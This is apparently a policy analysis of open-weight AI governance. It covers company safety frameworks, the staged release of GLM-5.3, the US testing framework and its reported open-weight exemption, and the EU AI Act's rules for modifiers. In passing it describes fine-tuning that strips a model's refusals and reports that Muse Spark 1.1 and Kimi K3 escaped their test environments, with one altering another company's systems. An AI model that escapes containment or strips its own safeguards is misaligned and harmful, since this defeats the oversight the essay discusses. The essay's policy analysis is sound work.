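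Three of the eight named contributors work for Z.AI, which publishes the kind of model the framework assesses. The recommendation of lower thresholds is more credible because it goes against Z.AI's commercial interest. But a threshold without a number can't stop any particular release, and Z.AI does not promise in the document to follow it. The framework is still an advance on November 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared eight companies and listed no safety framework for Z.AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

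### Rules against theft

Other companies' frameworks contain rules on theft that could affect open release. METR (2025) lists weight security among the elements these frameworks share, and defines it as measures to "prevent model weight access by unauthorized actors". Such a rule doesn't literally forbid publication, because a company that publishes its weights authorises everyone to have them. But the main reason to keep a dangerous model from criminals is that they might misuse it, and they could misuse a published model in the same way. It is therefore hard to see how a company could consistently publish a model that is too dangerous to let criminals steal.

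Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* deals with open release most directly. Meta assesses a model before adding safeguards and uses the result to decide which security measures the model needs. It then estimates the residual risk, taking into account how it plans to release the model. Meta says the same standards apply to open, API and closed releases, so the limit on risk is the same for each, but the form of release affects how much risk a model poses. The rules against weight theft don't prohibit publishing weights in general, since Meta counts sharing them among the benefits of openness. They would in effect prohibit it for a model that still needed strict protection after every other safeguard was in place.

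Meta tests a model with the tools available in the "proposed deployment scenario". This is a weakness for open releases, which have no single deployment scenario, so the result depends on how many harmful uses the testers think of.

Meta also promises a public report on each frontier release and an update if it later opens a closed model. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta committed to publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 five days after launching it as a closed model. Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market. A risk assessment that relied on Meta's own filters could be out of date within a week.

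OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. For gpt-oss, OpenAI kept the High level it uses for closed models but tested a version that its own researchers had maliciously fine-tuned. In May 2026, OpenAI supplemented the framework with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which safeguards depend partly on how the company distributes a model. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose residual risk is too high.

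The security section of that document covers "unreleased" weights, which leaves OpenAI free to publish others. But OpenAI could not publish a model that needs filters and monitoring to be acceptably safe, because other people's copies wouldn't have them. For Astra, one of its most capable models, OpenAI tightened the encryption and protection of the weights and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard.

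OpenAI's approach to manipulation risks, such as influence operations and election interference, suits open-weight models poorly. The company says that monitoring after deployment may address these risks better than testing before it. That is reasonable for ChatGPT, but an open-weight model would then get neither strong testing before release nor monitoring by its developer afterwards.

Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models private, so neither has had to decide what level of risk would rule out releasing a frontier model's weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes both companies' frameworks. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, in version 3.0 of September 2025, recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability it tracks. Publishing the weights of a model that had reached one of those capability levels would defeat the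 purpose of that security. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in version 2.2 of May 2025, required more protection against theft once a model crossed certain thresholds, which in effect barred publication. Anthropic's policy has contained fewer hard commitments since version 3.0, so whether it bars publication now depends more on the company's judgement.

The frameworks also differ in how large a buffer they leave between test results and thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and in whether they provide for deleting a model's weights or only for pausing development. Deleting the weights reduces risk much less once other people have copies.

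A company's threshold also binds only that company. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note that Anthropic had flagged Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated the same month, outperformed it on general benchmarks. As they acknowledge, those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so this doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, but it shows how little one developer's caution may achieve if another publishes a similar model.

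### Staged release in practice

A developer that is unsure whether its model crosses the threshold can widen access gradually. On 14 August 2026 Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

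noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the weights came out on 25 August, three days ahead of Z.AI's deadline. By early September, the model's page on Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads in the past month and 37 compressed versions.

Z.AI had protected the hosted model by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training remains when the weights are released, and it may not add much protection. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop attacks on software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary guardrails with the lasting approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking.

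Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, writing that Z.AI published the full weights only once its safety evaluations and preparations were complete. Their source is Z.AI's own announcement of 14 August, which came out 11 days before the weights, so it can only describe a plan. The model card gives detailed hacking scores but no results from safety evaluations and no findings from the security partners. The case usefully shows that a leading open-weight developer was willing to wait, but not that the partners' findings could have stopped the release.

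It is also not entirely clear how GLM-5.3's hacking ability arose. The model card calls it "emergent" and says it developed faster than Z.AI expected, while Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. Both accounts can be true, but if Z.AI trained the skill deliberately, it could have avoided some of the release problem by not doing so.

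Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, explains the purpose of each stage in more detail. Defenders first use the hosted model to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders then fine-tune it to build tools that detect attacks, while vetted safety researchers get access to its internal workings. The public gets monitored access before anyone decides whether to release the weights, so that the company can see what people try to do with the model.

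Hosted fine-tuning is the unusual step. It gives customers many of the benefits of open weights and allows more misuse than an ordinary API, but the company can still monitor for abuse and cut off users. The argument for this option is good, though Thinking Machines also has a commercial reason to favor it because it sells such a service, Tinker.

At every step, Thinking Machines would choose the most open option the evidence supports, and a model might never reach the final step. The company admits that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify each step or what should halt the process. It also hasn't had to use the stages on a frontier model. The weights of its own model, Inkling, were available at launch, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), though the company held back those of the smaller Inkling-Small for more testing. It had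 concluded from its own tests, work by four outside organisations and adversarial fine-tuning that neither model was likely to add materially to the risk existing open models already posed.

Özcan and colleagues would make some of the intermediate stages permanent. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights, through an application process like the UK Biobank's for medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting a copy.

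Sandboxes keep the developer in control, but somebody has to pay for them. Verified downloads are riskier because they rely on every recipient's honesty and computer security. If one of 500 approved laboratories leaks its copy, the weights become public without the developer having decided to release them.

### Whether delay achieves anything

A sceptic could argue that staging a release only postpones an irreversible step, and may even make a risky release look responsible. GLM-5.3 is as easy to misuse after 25 August as it would have been on 14 August, and an attacker who wanted the weights only had to wait 11 days.

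The reply is that defenders can use the time to fix flaws, which then stay fixed. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Thinking Machines compares early access for defenders with the private notice that security researchers give software makers before publishing a flaw.

Z.AI's eleven-day delay was also short by that comparison. Researchers commonly allow about 90 days, and many organisations take longer than that to install a fix once it exists. Eleven days is enough time to warn the makers of a few important programs, but not enough for a hospital to update its equipment.

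Defenders may already have had longer than 11 days, since closed models usually reach a given ability months before open ones. Two closed models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored well above GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench when Z.AI announced it. A short extra delay adds little when closed models are ahead, but is much more valuable if an open model is the first to reach a new ability. The head start from closed models helps only defenders who can use them for their work. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the guardrails on American models blocked its requests. Delaying the release of weights hurts such defenders as well as helping them.

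The early stages of a release can change the decision to publish if the developer has announced a condition for publication rather than a date. A developer that has announced a date will publish the weights regardless of what early users find, and the sceptic is then mostly right that the risk has only moved. Larch's developer could announce that it will publish only when the specially trained version succeeds in no more than one attempt in ten against updated networks, and it could ask an outside laboratory to run the test. If defenders didn't fix enough flaws, Larch would stay on the company's servers, perhaps until other open models had overtaken it.

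## Whether open-weight models should be exempt from government review

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can ask outsiders to check how dangerous the model could become. A government is an obvious choice because it knows more than most companies about real attacks and has no model to sell. In August 2026, the United States finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Officials have reportedly exempted open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw if a danger is discovered after release.

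### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to design the framework with developers. They also had to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, makes that determination.

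A participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. This staged release lets partners such as critical infrastructure operators use the model to strengthen their systems before the public gets it. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

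The order's tests cover only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology wouldn't qualify. The order also gives officials no authority to create mandatory licensing. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

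The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. A model qualifies based on its capabilities, regardless of how its developer plans to release it, so any exemption must come from the framework itself.

### What officials confirmed and what others reported

Officials have confirmed very little about the framework. On 3 August one told reporters that it was final and that companies would meet at the White House the next day to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*). Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, points out that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The administration could therefore publish it.

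| Feature of the framework | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| Developers take part voluntarily | The June order |
| The government gets up to 30 days of early access | The June order |
| The tests measure hacking ability | The June order |
| Officials finished the framework by the deadline | A White House official |
| It covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability | Anonymous sources |
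| Open-weight models are exempt | Anonymous sources |
| Submitted models stay in secure environments, with limits on access by the developer's own staff | Press reports |
| Exempt models could face review later if their abilities jump | Press reports |

There is fairly good evidence that the policy exempts open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who described the exemption. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites other sources who gave a similar account, though Nolan writes only that open-weight models "appear" to be outside the framework.

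The exemption's terms are much less clear. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. It is also unclear how the exemption treats a model that starts out closed. Meta committed to publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 five days after launching it as a hosted model. If that plan made it an open model from the start, a developer could avoid review by promising to publish later. Otherwise, Meta could have faced review during the five days before the weights were published, when review mattered least.

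Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on American press reports, raises the possibility of later review. This would work for a developer's next model, but a review can do little about a model whose weights have already been released. A government also may not notice a jump in capability in time, since further training alone can produce one, as it did with GLM-5.3.

By early December, there was no public sign that the administration had changed the exemption, but it had obtained broader promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point safety plan in September, built around independent audits and internal controls. The companies later agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By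 31 December, each should have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor, and a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later.

These promises apply to companies, and Stan lists no exception for open weights, so Meta's auditor could presumably look at its open releases too. But the promises are voluntary, the auditors have no deadline, and most developers who publish weights have not signed. In October an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, named open-weight security among the priorities for the White House task force behind the plan (Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

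### The case for an exemption

Defenders of open models had been campaigning all summer. In July more than 30 companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to support continued access to open models (Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*). In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. He says they set out to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models and "overshot". He agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but doesn't think it follows that they should be exempt from review.

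The case for exempting them has three main premises:

1. Testing a model with its safeguards on reveals little if users can remove them.
2. Review is a burden that small developers can least afford.
3. Restricting American open models would hand the field to foreign ones.

### Do removable safeguards make testing pointless?

The first premise is true in a limited sense, since users can easily remove a model's refusals. MacCarthy himself gives the example of Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer would have worked, so the example shows that the refusals were gone but doesn't show how dangerous the model was.

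The June order calls for tests of what a model can do, and removing its safeguards leaves that ability intact. Government testers with Larch's weights could test the model as released, with its refusals removed, and after further training. The fact that safeguards can be removed is therefore a good reason to test the worst case rather than skip evaluation.

MacCarthy replies that closed models can lose their safeguards too, through fine-tuning or distillation (training a second model on the first one's answers). This is the weaker part of his case, because the developer of a closed model can watch for both and cut off the customers responsible.

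MacCarthy is more persuasive about ordinary use. Most people who download a model want to get work done and have no reason to remove its safeguards, so the safeguards still protect them and those around them. Models can also cause harm when no criminal is involved. An outside firm set up a security test of Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 incorrectly, which let the model reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also escaped from its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. MacCarthy can't see why Meta should test Muse Spark 1.2 less rigorously than its predecessor just because it plans to publish the weights, and there is no good answer to that objection.

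However, adding open models to the framework might not address that concern. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the government's tests, which measure how well a model can attack a network. A model's score on them doesn't show whether it will stay within its instructions. MacCarthy wants a broader, eventually mandatory programme that includes continued assessment after release. His argument supports including open models in that programme more than in the existing narrow one.

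### Who would bear the burden?

A month's wait could hurt a small company with one product, especially if its own staff can't use the model freely during the review. Small developers also have less access to the people making the rules. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework.

An exemption for open weights would be a poorly targeted way to help small developers. It would benefit Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, and do nothing for a start-up that keeps its weights private. The reported threshold would already spare most small developers, because few of them can train a model with state-of-the-art hacking ability. If the threshold covered too many of them, officials could raise it or offer to pay for the tests.

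Nolan reports that some open developers fear the exemption will lead customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Exempt developers may also miss out on the government's help in finding trusted partners. The White House order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. If an open-weight model can never be a covered model, its developer will have to find these organizations without that help.

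How much the exemption matters depends on whether the framework is really voluntary. If it is, open developers could decline to take part, and the government would lose nothing by inviting them. But MacCarthy calls it "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses may fear export controls or other retaliation. Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street, who dislikes regulation while MacCarthy wants it, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) similarly treat compulsory approval as close to what the administration already does.

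If supporters of the exemption are right, it spares open developers pressure from officials who apply secret thresholds. Wanting to avoid that pressure is reasonable, but OpenAI and Anthropic face it too, and publishing the rules would help everyone.

### Would review favour foreign models?

Hedlin gives the most detailed argument about foreign competition. Chinese open-weight models are spreading in other countries, and American closed models can't easily displace them because open models are often cheaper and users can run them on their own systems. He argues that if American companies left the open-weight market, the world would be left with more dangerous models. Hedlin opposes a ban on open-weight models, but he still expects them to need a different kind of safety regulation.

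A 30-day review is much milder than a ban, but it can still delay a model's release. According to Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model was 84 days behind the best Chinese one in early December. If a review delayed release by the full 30 days, that gap would grow to 114 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because a developer can prepare the launch or give defenders early access while the government runs its tests. Most open models would fall below the threshold for review and face no delay.

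Nolan correctly notes that the exemption seems to leave the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, outside government review. Ending the exemption wouldn't change that, because the framework reportedly covers only American models, and Moonshot is very unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. The change would affect companies like Meta and the start-up Reflection AI, so the third premise is right that an American scheme would burden only American developers.

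MacCarthy proposes to remove that imbalance by making safety review a condition of selling any model in the United States, whether open or closed, foreign or domestic. He thinks this would also give the government something to bargain with in talks with China. The requirement would remove the imbalance only within the United States, and only if the government could keep out models that failed the review.

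Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who produce frontier open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety. Developers would have to pass a safety review to get paid, but they would not need permission to publish. The plan is expensive, and the criteria would have to include tests of modified versions, or the government would be paying for safeguards that someone could quickly remove.

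### The timing of the review

Dahlkamp and colleagues mention another possible reason for the exemption, which is that open models don't yet match the top American ones. But that is a reason not to need an exemption, because an open model below the threshold would escape review anyway. The exemption affects only open models that reach the threshold.

Early review is most valuable for open-weight models. If somebody discovers a serious fault a month after release, the developer of a hosted model can fix it that day, while people may keep using faulty copies of an open-weight model for years.

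MacCarthy hardly uses this argument, although it supports his conclusion better than the comparison with distillation does. An open-weight release can't be reversed, which is a reason to review the model earlier and more thoroughly than a hosted one. The simplest reform would apply the same capability threshold to every American model and let testers modify the weights of any model whose developer plans to publish them. The government still couldn't stop a release under the June order, but the developer would know what the model could do before releasing it irreversibly.

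### Testing a model after its release

Once the weights are public, a government doesn't need the developer's cooperation to test the model. Its testers can download the model, run it on their own machines, remove its refusals and train it further. They can also use classified tests without showing them to anyone, and repeat the tests a year later with better tools. In these respects an open-weight model is easier to examine than a closed one that the government may see for only 30 days.

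CAISI assessed the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, working with the UK AI Security Institute on Kimi K3. Tests like these are the only form of review that applies equally to foreign and American open models.

| When the government tests | Does it need the developer's help? | What it can test | What the results can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | Yes | Everything, if the developer shares the weights | The release itself, the safeguards and the time defenders get |
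| While the developer only hosts the model | No, an ordinary account is enough | Mostly the model with its safeguards on | Whether the weights come out, if the developer listens |
| After the weights are public | No | Everything, including modified versions | Warnings, software fixes and expectations of the next model |

The middle stage lasted less than two weeks for both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so results can easily arrive too late to affect the decision. The UK AI Security Institute published its comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 in December, after Kimi's weights had become public in November.

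Testing a model after release still has some use. A bank can decide not to adopt the model, a software company can fix the flaws that the model exploits, and other governments can stop assuming that open models are too weak to matter. But by then, the people most likely to misuse the model may already have it. Testing after release is a good fallback for Chinese models, which Washington has little chance of seeing earlier. If the government relies on it for American models too, it gives up the chance to act on the findings before release.

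### State laws and the bills before Congress

California and New York regulate frontier developers whether or not they publish their models' weights, while the EU AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025 and should take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law more closely.

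Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report on each new model's risks, whether they host the model or give its weights away. The revenue limit reduces the burden on small developers, but a small company could also release a very dangerous open model and escape most of the duties.

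Some of the duties are poorly suited to open-weight models. New York requires developers to protect "unreleased" weights, a duty that ends once they publish them. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, but a developer may never hear about an incident involving someone else's copy of its model.

Neither California nor New York requires approval before release. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited deploying a model with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but negotiations with Governor Hochul removed that prohibition. It would probably have affected open releases most, since a developer would have had to consider what others could do with the weights. The two laws mainly give the public information, and how much they give will depend partly on enforcement. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but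 Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will matter well beyond the state.

Three proposals for stronger measures were pending in Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
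| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues describe no separate rules for open and closed models in their comparison of the three bills. The bills may still contain such rules, since the comparison summarises long texts in a few paragraphs. An exemption could also easily be added as the bills move through Congress, and the campaign that preceded the August framework suggests that somebody will ask for one.

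Without an exemption, open-weight models would need approval under the MONITOR Act before publication, while review could still prevent harm, but a developer would have to show that its model was safe in other people's hands. The SAFE AI Act would require tests even earlier, before a company uses a model internally. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, though, and Moonshot needed only about four months to get from Kimi K3 to a model comparable with Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but would have to use them on an open-weight model before the developer uploaded the weights.

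## Providers and modifiers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already sets binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, including those who publish the weights. It exempts some open-source models from part of the paperwork, but not the most capable ones. The duties fall on a model's "provider", which is usually the developer and only rarely someone who later modifies the model.

### Who is a provider, and of what

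Under the Act, a provider is a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever the provider is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, so the provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the platform that hosts it. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

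A developer outside the EU can avoid these duties by clearly prohibiting use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a system and puts that system into service in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. A European hospital that did this after overlooking the prohibition in the licence could have to meet the developer's duties without having the developer's records.

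A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that much compute. Some models that fail this test can still count as general-purpose, while a model that only transcribes speech doesn't, however much compute was used to train it.

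A *systemic risk* is a risk specific to the most advanced models that can spread widely and could significantly affect the EU market, through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough to pose such risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will, which often means before training has finished. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This matters because efficient training could produce a dangerous model with less compute.

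A provider can contest the label by showing that its model isn't among the most advanced, but not by pointing to the model's safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. This is the right approach for open-weight models, because users may remove the safeguards within a week of release.

| Training compute | Usual status | Duties if the provider releases the model as open source |
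|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 FLOP | Not a general-purpose model | None of those for general-purpose models |
| 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model with systemic risk | All of them, including risk assessment, mitigation, incident reporting and security |

### What the open-source exemption removes

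Under the exemption, the provider doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare documentation for companies that build on the model, or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

The provider still has to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting copyright holders' decisions to opt out of having their work used. It also has to publish a summary of the content it trained the model on.

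The European Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and economic growth, and that a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. Neither reason covers copyright, because nobody can tell from the weights which books the developer used or whether their authors had objected.

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, because publishing a model may be a fair substitute for describing it to the authorities but doesn't make it less dangerous. The Commission says a free licence isn't enough to exempt the provider of such a model.

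The exemption leaves deployers with less information about a model. According to the European Commission, the documentation for companies that build on a model normally covers where its training and testing data came from and how the provider selected them. The provider of an exempt model has to publish only the training summary, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical information needed to integrate it. With this information, a hospital could run the model but might not be able to judge whether it is suitable for summarising patients' notes.

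### Testing the conditions on two releases

To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage clearly enough for people to exercise those rights, and it can't make money from access to the model.

These conditions are looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition. They don't require the training code to be released, and they allow licences to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. For example, a licence that forbids weapons work could meet the conditions.

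Suppose that Larch's developer also trains a smaller model, Larch Mini, with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This makes it a general-purpose model below the threshold for systemic risk. The company publishes the weights under a licence that is free for everyone except firms with more than 100 million monthly users, which must negotiate their own terms.

Larch Mini doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption, even though its licence restricts only a handful of firms. The Commission lists limits based on the number of users among the terms that disqualify a licence. The company may still publish the weights, but it has to prepare the documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. These duties are light, and a large company might well accept them to avoid giving its model to competitors.

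Suppose the company drops the restriction and also sells access to a hosted version of Larch Mini. The model qualifies because anyone can still download the weights for free. If the hosted version were the only way to use the model, it would not qualify, both because the weights wouldn't be public and because the company would be charging for access.

| Arrangement | Does it rule out the exemption? |
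|---|---|
| Free for research, with a paid licence for commercial use | Yes |
| Free download, with optional paid support | No |
| Free download, but the model needs paid support to work | Yes |
| Access only through the provider's own website, free but with advertising | Yes |
| Free download in exchange for personal data that the company uses commercially | Yes |
| Free download after an identity check made for security | No, if the check doesn't discriminate unfairly |

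The last row allows only limited control over who gets the model, because the licence must also let recipients pass it on. The company can check the first person who downloads Larch Mini, but that person can then give it to anyone. A developer that wanted only approved laboratories to have the weights would have to forbid redistribution and would therefore lose the exemption.

The conditions may also slightly discourage staged release. While a company offers a model only through an API, its weights aren't public, so the exemption presumably doesn't apply yet. A company that waits a month to watch how people use the model before publishing the weights would therefore have to produce documentation it could have avoided by publishing them on the first day. This shouldn't matter much for the most dangerous models, since those above 10^25 FLOP don't get the exemption.

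### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act recognises that people may fine-tune a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission thinks modifiers should become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

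| What the modifier knows about the original's training compute | The line |
|---|---|
| It knows the figure or can estimate it | One third of that figure |
| It can't, and the original poses systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| It can't, and the original doesn't pose systemic risk | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so the total is roughly:

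*training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens*

If Larch Mini has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 5 trillion tokens, its training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold for modifiers is one third of that, or 10^24 FLOP.

Fine-tuning Larch Mini on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 80 novels, would take 6 × 10^11 × 10^7, or 6 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1/170,000 of the threshold. A modifier would need about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach it. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, a modifier in effect exceeds the threshold by using more than a third as many tokens as the developer did.

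If nobody could estimate Larch Mini's training compute, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The fine-tuning would still use less than one five-thousandth of that. Somewhat oddly, a developer can lower the threshold for everyone who modifies its model by keeping its training compute secret, and a developer with the exemption doesn't have to document that figure.

A modifier who becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only the modification and the new data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of duties for such models and must notify the Commission. A large modification can also turn an ordinary model into a systemic-risk model, because the compute used to train the original counts towards the total. For example, adding 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 would bring the total to 1.1 ×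 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold.

### How a cheap change escapes the rule

Ten million tokens is far more than anyone needs to remove a model's refusals. Someone could therefore turn a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks into one that always helps, and upload it, while staying far below the one-third threshold. But a company that trained Larch Mini on 2 trillion tokens of Finnish and Estonian would become a provider, even if the result was no more dangerous than the original.

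The rule can also fail to cover training that adds dangerous abilities, as Z.AI's training of GLM-5.3 did. The Commission treats all later work by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a provider of a systemic-risk model has to keep assessing it as it changes. If another company had done the same training on GLM-5.2's public weights, it would have had no such duty unless it used more than a third of the original compute.

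Several modifiers can also work on the same model in turn. If three of them each use 30% of the original training compute, their combined compute is 90% of the original, but none of them has exceeded the threshold. The guidelines don't specify how to treat successive modifications like these.

The one-third compute threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could reasonably argue that removing the refusals from a systemic-risk model meets the underlying test of significantly changing its risk, however little compute this takes. However, in its answers to common questions, the Commission tells modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier who relied on that would have a good defence. The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude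 a hobbyist who uploads a modified model for free.

The Commission set the compute threshold high mainly to spare the vast majority of developers "excessive regulatory burden". It acknowledges that few modifications reach the threshold today, and expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute. It also argues that a modification of this size probably involves a lot of new data, which is relevant to copyright and to companies that build on the model. This is a good argument for the duties in those two areas, because compute is a decent measure of how much new material went into a model. It is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model became.

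For systemic-risk models, the Commission also reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, so the modifier should assess it. By the same logic, the provider can foresee smaller changes, including the removal of refusals, and should allow for them before release.

This division of work is sensible because thousands of people may fine-tune the same model, and it is much more efficient for the developer to test once for an obvious attack than for every hospital and start-up to write a risk assessment. A lower threshold would burden hospitals and start-ups but do little about people who remove refusals on purpose, since they are unlikely to file the paperwork. A better-targeted rule might cover anyone who knowingly distributes a version of a systemic-risk model without its safeguards, however little compute the modification used.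 At present, such a person usually has no duties as a provider, though other laws, such as those on product liability, may apply.

### The Code of Practice, commitment by commitment

So the original provider is largely responsible for foreseeable tampering, at least for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a provider can show that it complies with the Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), which sets out ten commitments on safety and security.

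| Commitment | Can an open-weight provider meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Adopt a safety and security framework | As written |
| 2. Identify systemic risks | As written |
| 3. Analyse those risks | Testing as written, but monitoring after release needs adapting |
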